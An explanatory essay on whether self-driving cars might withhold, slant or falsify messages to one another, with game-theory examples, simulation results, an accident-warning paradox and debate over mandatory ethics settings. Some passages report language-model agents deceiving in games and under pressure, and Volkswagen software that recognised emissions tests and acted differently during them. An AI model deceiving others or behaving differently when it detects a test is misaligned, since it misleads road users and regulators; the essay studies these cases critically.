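The simplest way to hide information is to send nothing. A car might change lanes without announcing it, or detect a stopped lorry and not warn other cars. Other companies would find it hard to prove that the silence was deliberate, since a car with a broken radio also sends nothing.

A car that withholds information does most harm when other cars' sensors work badly. In *Vehicle Communication Strategies for Simulated Highway Driving*, Resnick, Kulikov and colleagues (2018) trained groups of twelve simulated cars, some with V2V messages and some without, to reach a motorway exit without crashing. Among cars whose training included fog, which shortened the range of their laser sensors, 86 per cent succeeded in foggy tests with messages and 70 per cent without. Among cars that trained and drove in clear weather, messages changed the success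 rate by less than one percentage point. The training was unstable, so these figures are rough, but a car in fog depends heavily on its neighbours' messages and is unlikely to notice if they leave something out.

Selective disclosure means sending only true statements but choosing them to mislead. A car that wants room might truthfully report that the road is wet and a lorry is close behind, but omit that it can still stop with ten metres to spare. Resnick and colleagues let some of their cars choose which of the twelve items in a V2V message to send. This brought no improvement, and the cars often spent the whole run turning on the spot. They all ran the same software, however, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a car would conceal from a rival.

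A false statement, such as "I cannot brake" from a car with working brakes, is more direct but riskier for the company, because investigators may later compare the message with the car's own data. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski (2026) had language models play 1,100 games of Among Us, in which hidden impostors try to avoid being found out. The impostors mostly equivocated instead of lying outright, and their deception rarely helped them win. Cars that exchange standard V2V messages have less room to equivocate, since a field for braking ability requires a number.

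Cars also communicate by moving. If a car accelerates towards a gap, other drivers will assume that it is going to enter. This can be a bluff, but a risky one, because the car then needs a longer distance to stop if nobody yields.

### Reasons that exist before any encounter

A car may also withhold information for reasons unrelated to any particular opponent, such as privacy. Anyone with enough receivers could use a car's broadcasts of position and heading to track it, unless the messages are anonymous, as Volkswagen's are. Information about occupants is even more sensitive. Broadcasting that a child is aboard could help other cars protect her, but few parents would want their car to do so.

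Liability is another possible reason. If a car broadcasts that its brakes are at 70 per cent of their normal strength and then hits somebody, the message is evidence that its software had detected the problem. A message that the car will give way could also become evidence if it fails to do so. A cautious legal department might therefore prefer cars that disclose as little as the rules allow.

There is better evidence that companies withhold data to protect trade secrets. Sandhaus and colleagues (2025), in *My Precious Crash Data*, interviewed twelve employees of self-driving car companies who work with safety data such as records of crashes and near-crashes. Companies rarely share these records, although sharing them could make everybody's cars safer. The Cornell University study found two main barriers, according to Kelley (2025), in *Why companies don’t share AV crash data*. The records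 reveal how a company's machine-learning models and infrastructure work, and the employees regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. A company can use data about a crash to train its software not to repeat the error, which rivals without the data cannot do. Even sharing within a company was "political and fraught". American and European rules require companies to report only basic facts, such as the month of the crash, the manufacturer and whether anyone was injured. These facts leave out the unexpected events that often cause accidents, such as somebody running into the road or a lorry losing its cargo.

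Each company would gain from its rivals' records but lose an advantage by publishing its own. Withholding records could therefore be a prisoner's dilemma, like programming cars never to make room for others, although twelve interviews can't establish how large the advantage is. Withholding records also makes cooperation in near-crashes harder, because in the assurance game each company needs to be confident that a rival's cars will give way. Near-crash records are among the best evidence it could have.

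Sandhaus and colleagues suggest separating the safety lesson of an accident from the company's technology. A company could describe the accident without releasing the raw video, or turn it into a test that every company's cars must pass. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) instead proposes requiring companies that test cars on public roads to share safety data, with more detail about crashes, near-crashes and disengagements (when the automated system stops driving).

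### The car that says it cannot brake

Suppose cars A and B are playing chicken with the earlier scores of 1 for holding course, 10 for giving way alone and 100 for a crash. In 5 per cent of encounters A cannot brake or swerve, perhaps because it is on ice. Only A knows when this is the case. A can first send the message "I cannot brake". B then commits to a move, and A sees that move and responds if it can.

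| | A can brake (95%) | A cannot brake (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| **B gives way** | A 1, B 10 | A 1, B 10 |
| **B holds course** | A 10, B 1 | A 100, B 100 |

If B holds course and A's brakes work, A gives way, because it then suffers 10 instead of 100. If B gives way, A holds course and suffers only 1.

With honest messages, nobody crashes. B gives way to the 5 per cent of cars that send the message and holds course against the rest, and its average harm is

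$$0.05 \times 10 + 0.95 \times 1 = 1.45$$

A's average is 9.55. But an A that can brake suffers 10 points if it is honest and 1 if it sends the message and B believes it. Lying spares A 9 points, so a company that cares only about its own customers will program its cars to send the message every time.

If every A sends it, B learns nothing. The chance that A really can't brake is still 5 per cent, and B compares

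$$\text{holding course:}\quad 0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 100 = 5.95$$

$$\text{giving way:}\quad 10$$

B holds course, and 5 per cent of encounters end in a crash that honest messages would have prevented. B's average harm rises from 1.45 to 5.95 and A's from 9.55 to 14.5. The lying cars don't benefit, because they still have to give way and suffer a harm of 10, as they would have if they had been honest. The extra harm falls entirely on the truthful cars and the cars they hit.

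B might still act on the message if only some companies lied. Let *q* be the share of messages that are true. B then loses 1 + 99*q* points on average by holding course, so it should give way if *q* is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If 5 per cent of cars truly can't brake, *q* stays above 1/11 as long as fewer than about 53 per cent of the others lie. But while B gives way, every honest company could save its customers 9 points by starting to lie, and once enough of them do, B ignores the message. Giving way only to cars that send the message therefore can't be stable, because every car would then send it.

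If more than one A in eleven truly couldn't brake, B would yield to every claim, however many were lies, so less reliable brakes would eliminate the crashes. At 10 per cent, for instance, B would lose 10.9 on average by holding course, so it would yield and lose 10 every time. If messages were honest, it would lose 1.9 on average.

Five per cent is surely too high for real cars in most conditions. If only one car in 1,000 couldn't brake, B would have even less reason to believe the message, and honest messages would prevent one crash in every 1,000 encounters. The result also assumes that there is no penalty for lying. It would change if A faced a penalty of more than 9 points for a false claim, or if B could check A's brakes in time.

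### How much can cheap talk convey?

Game theorists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that take no effort or resources to send, bind nobody and can't be checked. Such messages can still be useful. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed a sender who knows something that a receiver needs to know before acting. They showed that the sender can convey more precise information when its interests are closer to the receiver's.

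Their standard example can be applied to a car asking another for room. Car A needs between 0 and 2 metres, with every amount equally likely. Car B wants to give exactly what A needs, because moving further takes it closer to the edge of the road. A would like 0.2 metres more than it needs. Each car's loss grows with the square of the distance from its ideal. If B believed whatever figure A sent, A would add 0.2 metres. B would then learn to subtract 0.2 metres and A would have to exaggerate more, so exact figures can't be trusted.

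A never gains by lying if it can choose only between two vaguer messages. It sends "a little" if it needs less than 0.6 metres and "a lot" if it needs more. B responds with the average need in each case, which is 0.3 or 1.3 metres. If A needs exactly 0.6 metres, it would prefer 0.8, which is halfway between B's two responses, so both messages are equally good. If it needs less, "a little" gets a response closer to what it prefers, and if it needs more, "a lot" does.

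If A wanted only 0.1 metres extra, there could be three credible messages. If it wanted half a metre or more, no message would be credible, and B would do best to ignore A and always move one metre, the average need. If their interests were identical, A could send the exact figure. Real consequences are less regular, since moving ten centimetres too little may cause a collision, while moving ten too many may not matter at all.

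B learns nothing from the braking claim because cars that can brake and cars that can't both want B to give way, so both would send the same message. Most hazard warnings are much easier to believe. For example, a car that has broken down just beyond a blind bend has every reason to warn approaching cars.

### Simulations in which selfish drivers communicate

In *Modelling Implicit and Explicit Communication Between Road Users*, Bitar, Solernou Crusat and Watling (2024) reached a more hopeful result by simulating lane changes in which each vehicle maximised only its own payoff. The car in the main lane first makes room for a joining car or speeds up to block it, and the joining car then joins or waits. The joining car doesn't know whether the other driver is paying attention (true 75 per cent of the time) and whether that driver will tailgate anyone who joins against their wishes (true of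 40 per cent of drivers).

The main-lane driver's acceleration, eye contact and gestures provide clues about whether the driver is distracted. If the driver makes eye contact, for example, the estimated chance of distraction, calculated with Bayes' theorem, falls from 25 per cent to about 2 per cent. If the driver doesn't, it rises to 76 per cent.

The payoff was at most zero. Discomfort, short gaps and lost speed or time lowered it, and a crash subtracted 250 points. In the "transparent" version, the cars knew each other's physical limits and preferences. In the "blind" version, each mostly assumed the other was like itself. Bitar and colleagues ran 30,000 encounters for each row below.

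| Version | Signals | Payoff, main-lane car | Payoff, joining car | Near misses | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent | None | −0.776 | −0.619 | 47 | 2 |
| Transparent | Acceleration only | −0.735 | −0.580 | 35 | 1 |
| Transparent | All | −0.731 | −0.569 | 32 | 1 |
| Blind | None | −1.154 | −0.967 | 63 | 14 |
| Blind | Acceleration only | −1.085 | −0.909 | 74 | 12 |
| Blind | All | −1.017 | −0.827 | 74 | 9 |

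Signals improved the average payoff of both cars, including the sender. In the transparent version, most of the gain came from acceleration alone, and the further gain from eye contact and gestures was not statistically significant. In the blind version, crashes fell from 14 to 9, but near misses, in which the cars came within half a second of each other, rose from 63 to 74. Bitar and colleagues suggest that joining cars took more calculated risks when they had more information. The crash counts are so small that chance may explain some of the change.

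The simulation shows that a selfish driver can do better by sending informative signals than by sending none. It does not show that honesty is better than lying, because the researchers fixed how often main-lane drivers sent each signal. Attentive, cooperative drivers gave a friendly sign 80 per cent of the time and a threatening one 10 per cent of the time. A selfish driver who wanted the other car to wait might do best to look threatening every time. If all drivers did so, joining cars would learn to ignore threats, just as B learned to ignore the braking claim.

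In a follow-up, *To Signal or Not to Signal?* (2026), Bitar and colleagues let the joining car hide its plans. It could indicate, which gave the main-lane car a chance to block it, or pull across without warning. Across both versions, it indicated in only 38 per cent of encounters. In the blind version, its average payoff was −0.654 when it had to indicate every time and −0.435 when it could choose. More surprisingly, the choice also raised the main-lane car's average payoff, from −0.952 to −0.809. Crashes fell from 0.04 to 0.01 per cent of encounters, and near misses from 0.43 to 0.19 per cent. In the transparent version, where no crashes occurred with or without the choice, the joining car still gained from having it, but the main-lane car lost slightly.

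Hiding the plan made the encounters safer because it kept the two cars from competing. The blind version produced 115 crashes in which the joining car indicated, the main-lane car tried to block it, and it joined anyway. When Bitar and colleagues reran the same encounters with the option to stay silent, none ended in a crash. In 87 of them, the main-lane car would have let the joining car in after all.

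But in this simulation, silence also let the joining car move first, because a main-lane car could not block a car that pulled across without warning. The joining car might have done just as well by announcing the move as it began. When it started to force its way in and had to abort, its payoff was about 2.6 times as bad as when it indicated and then waited. The simulation did not include false signals, which Bitar and colleagues distinguish from silence. They warn that intentional deception would conflict with the safety and transparency standards for self-driving cars.

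### Cars that negotiate in words

Large language models, AI systems that produce text, could compose misleading messages that no engineer had written. Most experiments with language-model drivers give them no reason to mislead. *CoopReflect* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2025) placed such drivers in simulated scenes where accidents are likely. Every half second, each car chose a driving command and a message in English. If poor cooperation led to a collision or a standstill, the models discussed it afterwards and wrote themselves advice for the next attempt.

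Cui and colleagues assumed that the cars were cooperative and trained them to increase their total reward. In some scenes, a stationary truck received no reward of its own, but its messages could help others avoid a collision. The large models took ten seconds to decide. A compact model that learned from them took less than half a second, but a near-crash leaves only about that much time for communication.

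Other projects share this cooperative aim. *CoLMDriver* (2025) maximises the combined driving performance of all the cars, and *CoLMIN* (2026) has them negotiate a consensus. *LangCoop* (2025) uses ordinary language so that cars with different sensors and software can work together. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) treats language mainly as a way to make cars' intentions easier to inspect, and stresses that such systems still need accurate timing and safety checks.

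*GameChat* (Mahadevan, Zhang and Chandra, 2025) introduced a mild conflict between two simulated robots approaching a doorway or intersection, each on a private errand such as taking somebody to hospital or to the supermarket. Their language models send up to four messages each to settle whose errand is more urgent. The winner proceeds at full speed and the other slows down just enough to let it pass. The robot with the more urgent errand always went first, compared with half the time by chance.

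Mahadevan and colleagues prove that self-interested robots have no incentive to depart from this way of driving. The proof doesn't rule out a robot lying about its errand. A robot going to buy groceries would arrive sooner if it claimed to be going to hospital, and if every robot did this, the claim would be as useless as "I cannot brake". The experiment's prompt stressed that the models should remember their task correctly, and Mahadevan and colleagues warn that dishonest agents could exploit the models' honesty.

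*Sharing the Road* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026) describes an experiment in which the goals conflict openly. Two copies of Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small language model from Google, bargained over shares of a road, one representing all self-driving vehicles and the other all human-driven ones. In each of up to five rounds, each agent set a private target and announced a public claim, which could be higher than the target. They reached an agreement once their claims added up to no more than the whole road.

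When both agents had instructions to get as much road as possible, they agreed in 32 per cent of trials, compared with 99 per cent when both had instructions to be fair. Two aggressive agents agreed least often, in only 7 per cent of trials, when there were equal numbers of each kind of vehicle.

Giving the agents more knowledge could make agreement harder. In one set of trials, the human drivers' agent was supposed to be fair and its opponent was aggressive. They agreed 70 per cent of the time without background information on traffic and safety, but only 55 per cent of the time with it. The transcripts suggest that the fair agent used facts about reaction times and safe distances to justify larger claims. It may have been sincere, but the other side can't easily tell a sincere explanation from a selective one. The stakes were much lower than in a near-crash, because agents that failed to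 agree received shares in proportion to their traffic.

Language-model drivers may be more likely to believe lies than to tell them. In *CONSCIENTIA* (2026), agents travelled through a simplified New York while other agents, whose identities were hidden, tried to persuade them to take routes full of billboards. The travellers learned to be somewhat selective about whom they trusted, but remained highly vulnerable to persuasion. *DecepEval* (2026) tested nine leading models on professional tasks and found that pressure, incentives, opportunity and conflict made them more deceptive, even if they rarely deceived anyone otherwise. None of these experiments placed rival cars in a near-crash where one could gain by lying.

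### Have real cars lied to each other?

No production car is publicly known to have sent false messages to gain an advantage over another car. This isn't very reassuring, because cars would rarely gain anything by falsifying the hazard warnings they exchange today.

Volkswagen, however, has sold production cars programmed to deceive regulators. In 2015 it admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could recognise an emissions test and reduce pollution during the test. It had been selling some of these cars for more than six years.

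## Can sharing more information make roads less safe?

A company may have selfish reasons to stop its cars from sending hazard warnings, but honest warnings can also cause accidents if drivers take more risks whenever no warning arrives. Gould and Brown (2022) modeled this effect mathematically in *On Partial Adoption of Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communication* and found that when only some cars can receive warnings, showing them to their drivers can lead to more accidents than showing none.

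### How silence becomes reassurance

In the model, a very large number of drivers each choose to drive carefully or recklessly. A careful driver loses 1 unit, mostly time, if the road ahead is clear. A reckless driver loses *r* units, where *r* is more than 1, if there is an accident ahead, because the driver may become involved in it.

| | Accident ahead | No accident |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 0 | 1 |
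| **Reckless** | *r* | 0 |

If *P* is the probability of an accident, the expected loss is 1 − *P* for a careful driver and *rP* for a reckless one. Reckless driving therefore has the smaller expected loss when *P* is below 1/(1 + *r*), which is 25 per cent if *r* is 3. But more reckless driving also raises *P*. The model makes most sense as a description of traffic over a long period, in which drivers' habits cause the accidents that later drivers hear about.

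Equipped cars detect an accident with probability *q*, and the system's operator chooses what share of the detected accidents, *β*, to show to drivers. Anyone who sees a warning knows that there is an accident and drives carefully. An equipped driver who sees nothing has some reason to think the road is clear. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of an accident is then

$$\Pr(\text{accident} \mid \text{no warning}) = \frac{P(1-\beta q)}{1-\beta q P}$$

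which is lower than *P* whenever the system shows any warnings at all.

In Gould and Brown's main example, 90 per cent of cars have the equipment and *r* is 3. The accident probability rises in a straight line from 10 per cent if everybody is careful to 40 per cent if everybody is reckless. Without warnings, half the drivers are reckless and the accident probability is 25 per cent, at which a driver does equally well by being careful or reckless. If the system shows every accident it detects (81 per cent of all accidents), the accident probability is about 30 per cent. Equipped drivers who see no warning are all reckless, because their chance of an accident is only about 8 per cent. Drivers without equipment face the full 30 per cent and are all careful, but they make up only a tenth of the traffic. The accident probability peaks at about 34 per cent, when the system shows only 43 per cent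 of the accidents it detects.

*Information Design for Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communication* (Gould and Brown, 2022), a longer version of the study, adds false alarms to the model and finds that warnings can raise the accident rate with or without them.

### The corrected accident equation

Liu, Brown and Paarporn (2026), in *Adverse Effects of V2V Adoption on Road Safety*, found a mistake in the original model, which one of them had helped to write. The original equation averaged the number of reckless drivers over times with and without a warning, then calculated the accident probability for that average. But at any given moment the warning is either on or off. The corrected equation calculates the accident probability for each situation and then averages the two results:

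$$P = (1-\Pr(S))\,p(d_u) + \Pr(S)\,p(d_s), \qquad \Pr(S) = \beta q P$$

Here Pr(*S*) is the probability of a warning, *d_u* and *d_s* are the shares of all drivers who are reckless without and with one, and *p* converts such a share into an accident probability. Solving for *P* gives

$$P = \frac{p(d_u)}{1+\beta q\,[\,p(d_u)-p(d_s)\,]}$$

If *p* is a straight line, the old and new equations agree, so the 30 per cent example still holds. They differ if *p* is a curve, as in Liu and colleagues' example, where *r* = 3.35, *p*(*z*) = 0.05 + 0.20√*z* and *q*(*y*) = 0.9√*y*. Here *z* is the share of reckless drivers and *y* is the share of cars with the equipment.

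At full adoption, *y* is 1 and the system detects 90 per cent of accidents. The accident probability is 5 per cent if everybody is careful and 25 per cent if everybody is reckless. Drivers with no information are indifferent between careful and reckless driving when the accident probability is 1/4.35, or 23.0 per cent. If the system shows no warnings, the probability settles at this level, with 81 per cent of drivers reckless. If fewer were reckless, accidents would be less likely and more drivers would choose to be reckless.

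Now suppose the system shows 35 per cent of detected accidents, so that *βq* is 0.315. All drivers are reckless without a warning and careful with one:

$$P = \frac{0.25}{1+0.315\times(0.25-0.05)} = \frac{0.25}{1.063} \approx 23.5\%$$

If the system shows every detected accident, *βq* is 0.9:

$$P = \frac{0.25}{1+0.9\times(0.25-0.05)} = \frac{0.25}{1.18} \approx 21.2\%$$

These are equilibria only if unwarned drivers prefer to be reckless, which requires them to estimate the danger at below 23.0 per cent.

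| Detected accidents shown | Unwarned driver's estimate | Unwarned drivers who are reckless | Accident probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | 81% | 23.0% |
| 35% | 17.4% | All | 23.5% |
| All | 2.6% | All | 21.2% |

The results match the paper's equilibrium table, which classifies outcomes by two thresholds. Drivers without equipment switch from reckless to careful when *P* passes 1/(1 + *r*), and unwarned drivers with equipment switch when it passes 1/(1 + *r*(1 − *βq*)). With no warnings, *P* is at the first threshold. When the system shows 35 per cent of warnings, the thresholds are 23.0 and 30.4 per cent, and *P* is between them at 23.5 per cent. When the system shows every warning, *P* is below both thresholds at 21.2 per cent. The original equation would have overestimated the danger in these last two cases, at 24.2 and 22.8 per cent, but ranked the three policies in the same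 order.

At full adoption, the accident probability rises to a peak of about 24.6 per cent when the system shows only 9 per cent of detected accidents, then falls back to 23.0 per cent when it shows about 49 per cent. Even a few warnings are enough for drivers to feel reassured when they don't get one. Once every unwarned driver is reckless, showing more accidents can't make them more reckless and only makes drivers careful more often.

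### Show every warning or none

Liu and colleagues prove two theorems. The first is that if the share of accidents shown stays fixed, the accident probability can increase as more cars get the equipment. With 35 per cent shown, for example, the probability stays at 23.0 per cent until about 94 per cent of cars are equipped, then climbs to 23.5 per cent. Liu and colleagues call this increase modest and say other parameters can produce larger ones.

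According to the second theorem, the accident probability never increases with adoption if the operator chooses the best share of warnings to show at each level of adoption. The best choice is always to show either every warning or none, as Gould and Brown had already found with the original equation. If the system shows none, the equipment does nothing, so the number of cars that have it doesn't affect accidents. If showing every warning is better than showing none, every unwarned driver is already reckless, with or without the equipment, so equipping more cars can only add caution.

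With the same parameters, showing everything does better than showing nothing only once about 79 per cent of cars are equipped. Below that level the two policies do equally well, because drivers without the equipment take more risks, which cancels out the caution of drivers who see warnings.

The second theorem offers limited comfort, because the best policy may be to switch the warnings off. Liu and colleagues show that warnings can reduce accidents only if *r* is less than (1 − *p*(0))/*p*(1), which is 3.8 in their example. If *r* is 10 instead of 3.35 and every car is equipped, the accident probability is 9.1 per cent with no warnings and 21.2 per cent with all of them. Warnings do more harm when accidents are more serious, because drivers would be much more careful without them. A real crash is surely more than ten times as bad as a few lost minutes, but the chance of meeting one on a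 given trip is also far below 5 per cent, so the example can't settle whether real warnings meet the condition.

### The informational Braess paradox

Both teams compare their results with a paradox about traffic. In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can make everyone's journey longer. In the *informational* Braess paradox, which Daron Acemoglu and colleagues analysed in 2018, the road already exists, and telling some drivers about it leaves those drivers worse off.

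A standard example of Braess's paradox can be adapted to show how more information can leave every driver worse off. Suppose 4,000 drivers can choose between two routes across a city. Each route has a wide stretch that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow stretch that takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The drivers divide equally, so each journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Then they all learn of a short cut, taking almost no time, that connects the two narrow stretches and avoids both wide ones. Everybody uses it, and the journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Nobody gains by going back to an old route, which would take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

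The warning model works in a similar way. Each driver responds sensibly to new information, but together their responses make the roads more dangerous. Informed drivers can still benefit. In the full-adoption example, a driver's average cost falls from 0.77 with no warnings to 0.54 when the system shows 35 per cent of accidents, even though accidents become more frequent. Drivers who see a warning avoid the accident ahead, and those who see none no longer lose time to needless caution.

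The longer version of Gould and Brown's study contains a starker example, in which 80 per cent of cars are equipped and *r* is 5. Showing every warning minimises the average cost, while showing none minimises accidents. By their formulas, going from none to all lowers the average cost from 0.83 to 0.60 but raises the accident probability from 17 to 40 per cent. In a case from their first paper, showing more warnings raises the average cost slightly, from 0.4889 to 0.4890, but under the corrected equation it lowers the cost slightly.

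These cost figures exclude the harm from the original accident. Careful drivers incur no cost when there is an accident, and reckless drivers incur one only for becoming involved in an accident that has already happened. Gould and Brown call the total "social cost", but it excludes the people who were hurt first, so the accident probability is the better measure of safety.

Neither version of the model has been tested against road data, and the parameters are illustrative. Drivers in the model also know exactly how often accidents happen and how many the system misses, whereas a real driver might not think about a warning light at all when it is off.

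Even if the model is right, it describes how cautious people become over many journeys, not the last second before an impact, when nobody has time to form a habit and a message can only help a car brake or steer. The model is no argument against sending such messages, since every driver in it who receives a warning becomes careful. A company that makes self-driving cars could avoid the problem by programming them not to drive faster when no warnings arrive, but its passengers would give up the time the warnings could have saved.

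### Lying for the other driver's benefit

Withholding a warning to keep people alert is a mild form of manipulation. In *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?*, Liu, Sun and Tian (2025) consider a stronger form, *benevolent deception*, which means showing a false intention to benefit the person who believes it, or both parties. An EHMI, or external human-machine interface, is the lights, arrows or text on the outside of a self-driving car that tell people what it is going to do.

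In their example, a human driver is turning left across the path of a self-driving car going straight. The car plans to go first but displays that it will yield, so the driver expects it to slow down and reach the crossing point later. Drivers who would still rather wait have to brake harder to pass behind a car they expect to arrive later. The self-driving car then goes first as planned, with a larger gap between the two than there would otherwise have been. Conversely, a car that plans to yield can display that it is going first, so that a driver who was going to turn ahead of it anyway speeds up and clears the crossing sooner.

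The lie works only if the human driver believes the display and still does what the car wanted. If the driver accepts the false offer to yield, both cars enter the crossing. To find out how often these conditions hold, Liu, Sun and Tian extracted 484 left-turn encounters from aerial video of a Shanghai junction and estimated the drivers' payoffs from their movements. They then calculated what would have happened if the car going straight had been self-driving and had a display.

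Deception would have succeeded in 40 of the 484 encounters. In 28 of them, the self-driving car's goal was to go first, and the turning car tended to be slow but accelerating. In the other 12, the goal was for the human to go first, and the turning car tended to be faster with lower acceleration. Among encounters where the cars would have passed the crossing point less than three seconds apart, deception increased the average gap from 2.12 to 2.23 seconds when the self-driving car went first and from 1.68 to 1.98 seconds when the human did.

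These gains are small, and the method is risky. The model correctly predicted the drivers' strategies in 83 per cent of the recorded encounters, so a car relying on it could have misjudged the other driver in about one in six. Displaying the car's real intention could also help. In 47 encounters it would have increased the two parties' combined payoff, though one party would have been worse off in 43 of them.

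Liu, Sun and Tian then tested the idea on 24 licensed drivers in a virtual-reality simulator. Among the twelve who did not know that deception was possible, the average gap was 2.80 seconds with no display, 3.27 seconds with a display that was always accurate, and 3.40 seconds with one that sometimes showed false information. Most of the improvement therefore came from having a display. The researchers emphasise six of these twelve people, whose average gap grew from 2.92 seconds with the accurate display to 3.59 seconds with the deceptive one. But if the published figures are simple averages, the average gap for the other six must have shrunk from about 3.6 to 3.2 seconds.

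The other twelve drivers knew beforehand that the display might be wrong on purpose. Their trust in it, on a scale from 0 to 10, averaged 5.2 after the truthful display and 4.6 after the one that could show false information, compared with 8.3 and 8.1 in the uninformed group. Knowing that deception was possible reduced trust far more than being deceived did, and the participants seem to have had trouble noticing the false information. The informed drivers were no less safe, and with the truthful display they left larger gaps than the uninformed group. But the two cars took longer to get through the junction, and longer still with a display than without one.

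Like the false message "I cannot brake", a benevolent lie works only while people believe that such messages are usually true. If drivers can't tell one company's displays from another's, a company that lies for their benefit could also make them doubt other companies' truthful displays. Liu, Sun and Tian conclude that a self-driving car should show its intention early and truthfully.

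## Would people choose cars that give way?

Somebody decides how a car will behave in a near-crash long before it happens. That could be the owner choosing from a menu of settings, the manufacturer selling everybody the same software, or the state. In the example of two companies that never make room for each other's cars, each company protects its own customers at other people's expense, presumably because the customers want it to. Surveys and experiments suggest that this is only partly true.

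### The case for a single setting

The philosophers Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2016 that the state should decide how self-driving cars act in the rare emergency in which somebody will die and the software determines who. They compared a *personal ethics setting*, which each owner selects, with a *mandatory ethics setting*, which is the same in every car.

1. Anyone who travels could be in the car that decides or among the people it endangers.
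2. If every car minimised the number of deaths, travel would be as safe as possible for everyone.
3. An owner whose own car puts its occupants first is safer still, whatever other owners choose.
4. Owners who are free to choose will therefore protect themselves. Even those who began with a harm-minimising setting will switch once they see that others are taking advantage of them.
5. More people then die than if everybody had minimised harm, so a mandatory setting is in everyone's interest.

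Gogoll and Müller would make the setting an industry standard that manufacturers must follow. In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović quotes their proposed rule: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

Their worked example has three people and two cars. *Autonomous cars*, Pan's (2022) seminar slides on the argument, reports that 1.5 people die on average if all the cars are selfish, and one if all minimise harm. These figures follow if one car carries two people and the other carries one, only one car can be saved, and each car is equally likely to be the one whose software decides. A selfish car saves its own occupants, so one person dies half the time and two die the other half. A harm-minimising car always saves the two people travelling together. The average chance of dying is therefore 1/2 per person with selfish settings and 1/3 with the mandatory harm-minimising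 setting.

To see whether this is a prisoner's dilemma, we also need the results when people choose different settings. Johanna, one of the three travellers, is equally likely to have any of the three seats. A car with two people saves them under either setting, so her own setting matters only if she is alone and her car decides, which has a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. If she is alone and the other car decides, which also has a probability of 1/6, she dies regardless. If she is one of the pair and the lone traveller's car decides, which has a probability of 1/3, she dies only if that traveller chose the selfish setting. Her total chance of dying is as follows.

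| | Others minimise harm | Others protect themselves |
|---|---|---|
| **Johanna minimises harm** | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| **Johanna protects herself** | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Johanna cuts her risk by 1/6 if she protects herself, whatever the others do. But if everybody does the same, each has a risk of 1/2 instead of 1/3. With these assumptions, choosing a setting is a prisoner's dilemma.

### When the dilemma disappears

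The case for the mandatory setting depends heavily on the assumption that Johanna is equally likely to have any seat. Suppose she is the lone traveller in a share *s* of these emergencies. Under the mandatory setting she dies in those cases, so her risk is *s*. If everybody is selfish, her risk is still 1/2. The mandatory setting is therefore better for her only if *s* is below 1/2, and a commuter who always drives alone could reasonably object to it. Gogoll and Müller noticed that their rule might encourage people to share cars. They also considered whether some people would pay companions to ride with them, but thought this highly unlikely.

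If each car carries one person, the mandatory setting saves no lives overall, because one person dies either way. Pedestrians have no setting to choose, so they gain from the rule without giving anything up, while someone who rides everywhere may be worse off.

Johanna also cares only about her own survival. Her selfish setting kills two people to save one, so she would choose to minimise harm if she valued a stranger's life at more than half of her own. If the other group were ten pedestrians, more than a tenth would be enough. People who valued strangers' lives this much would choose to minimise harm without a law requiring it.

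The claim that exploited owners will switch is harder to derive from the table. Johanna gains 1/6 by switching whether or not the others are selfish, so their selfishness gives her no additional reason to switch. In an assurance game, their selfishness would give her a reason, and publishing other owners' settings might be enough to stop her from switching.

The problem can arise even if owners have no settings to choose from. Bracanović quotes an example from 2019 by the psychologists Jean-François Bonnefon and Azim Shariff and the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan, in which two companies sell cars that each eliminate 80 per cent of road deaths. Of every 100 original deaths, 20 would remain. With the first company's cars, ten would be passengers and ten pedestrians. With the second's, two would be passengers and eighteen pedestrians. Buyers would flock to the second company, although its cars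 are no safer overall.

### Should cars have ethics settings at all?

Bracanović agrees that personal settings would lead to more deaths, but he rejects a mandatory setting too. He would give cars no rule for choosing one human life over another. He concedes that harm-minimising cars would save the most lives, but argues that the moral damage they cause outweighs the extra lives saved.

Part of this damage is to autonomy, because the state would take life-and-death decisions away from individuals. Supporters might reply that citizens could vote for the rule. Bracanović answers that a majority can be wrong, as in disputes about capital punishment. But a car without a setting also takes the decision away from its owner, so the autonomy objection seems to apply to his own proposal.

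He also objects that a mandatory setting uses people merely as means to save others. He compares it to doctors killing a healthy visitor to give his organs to five dying patients. An important difference is that the doctors need the visitor's organs, whereas a car that swerves away from five people and hits a sixth would still have saved the five if the sixth had not been there.

Bracanović's objection about fear is aimed at people who care mainly about consequences. He argues that if everybody knew any car might sacrifice them, the anxiety could outweigh the benefit. He considers the reply that today's accidents don't cause widespread terror, so fewer deaths should cause even less. He responds with John Harris's "survival lottery", a thought experiment in which a computer picks healthy people at random to die so that their organs can save several others. The lottery would also improve everyone's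 chances of survival, but people would still be horrified by it. Bracanović says he is making a conceptual point rather than a psychological prediction, so how frightened people would actually be is still an open question.

A car with no setting may not be possible in practice. Sebastian Krügel, of the Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt, argues that self-driving cars distribute risk between road users even in ordinary traffic, and that simple rules such as braking do not avoid the issue. When a car passes between a cyclist and a lorry, how close it goes to each affects who bears the risk, even if its software never compares lives. Similarly, when a neighbouring car needs room, moving over and staying put each leave somebody with more risk.

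### What buyers say they want

Gogoll and Müller assumed that people would choose to protect themselves. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) tested this in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, using six online surveys of American residents. Every survey included a scenario in which a car could kill its passenger to save pedestrians. Some of the results below are ratings on scales that run up to 100.

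| Participants | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 451 | Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save one pedestrian? | 23% said yes |
| 259 | How likely are you to buy a car that would sacrifice you and a relative? | Median 19, against 50 for a self-protective car |
| 267 | How many of 100 points would you give a car that kills its passenger to save ten? | Median 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars, 33 for one's own |
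| 376 | Should the law enforce the sacrifice if it saves ten? | Average between 33 and 46 |
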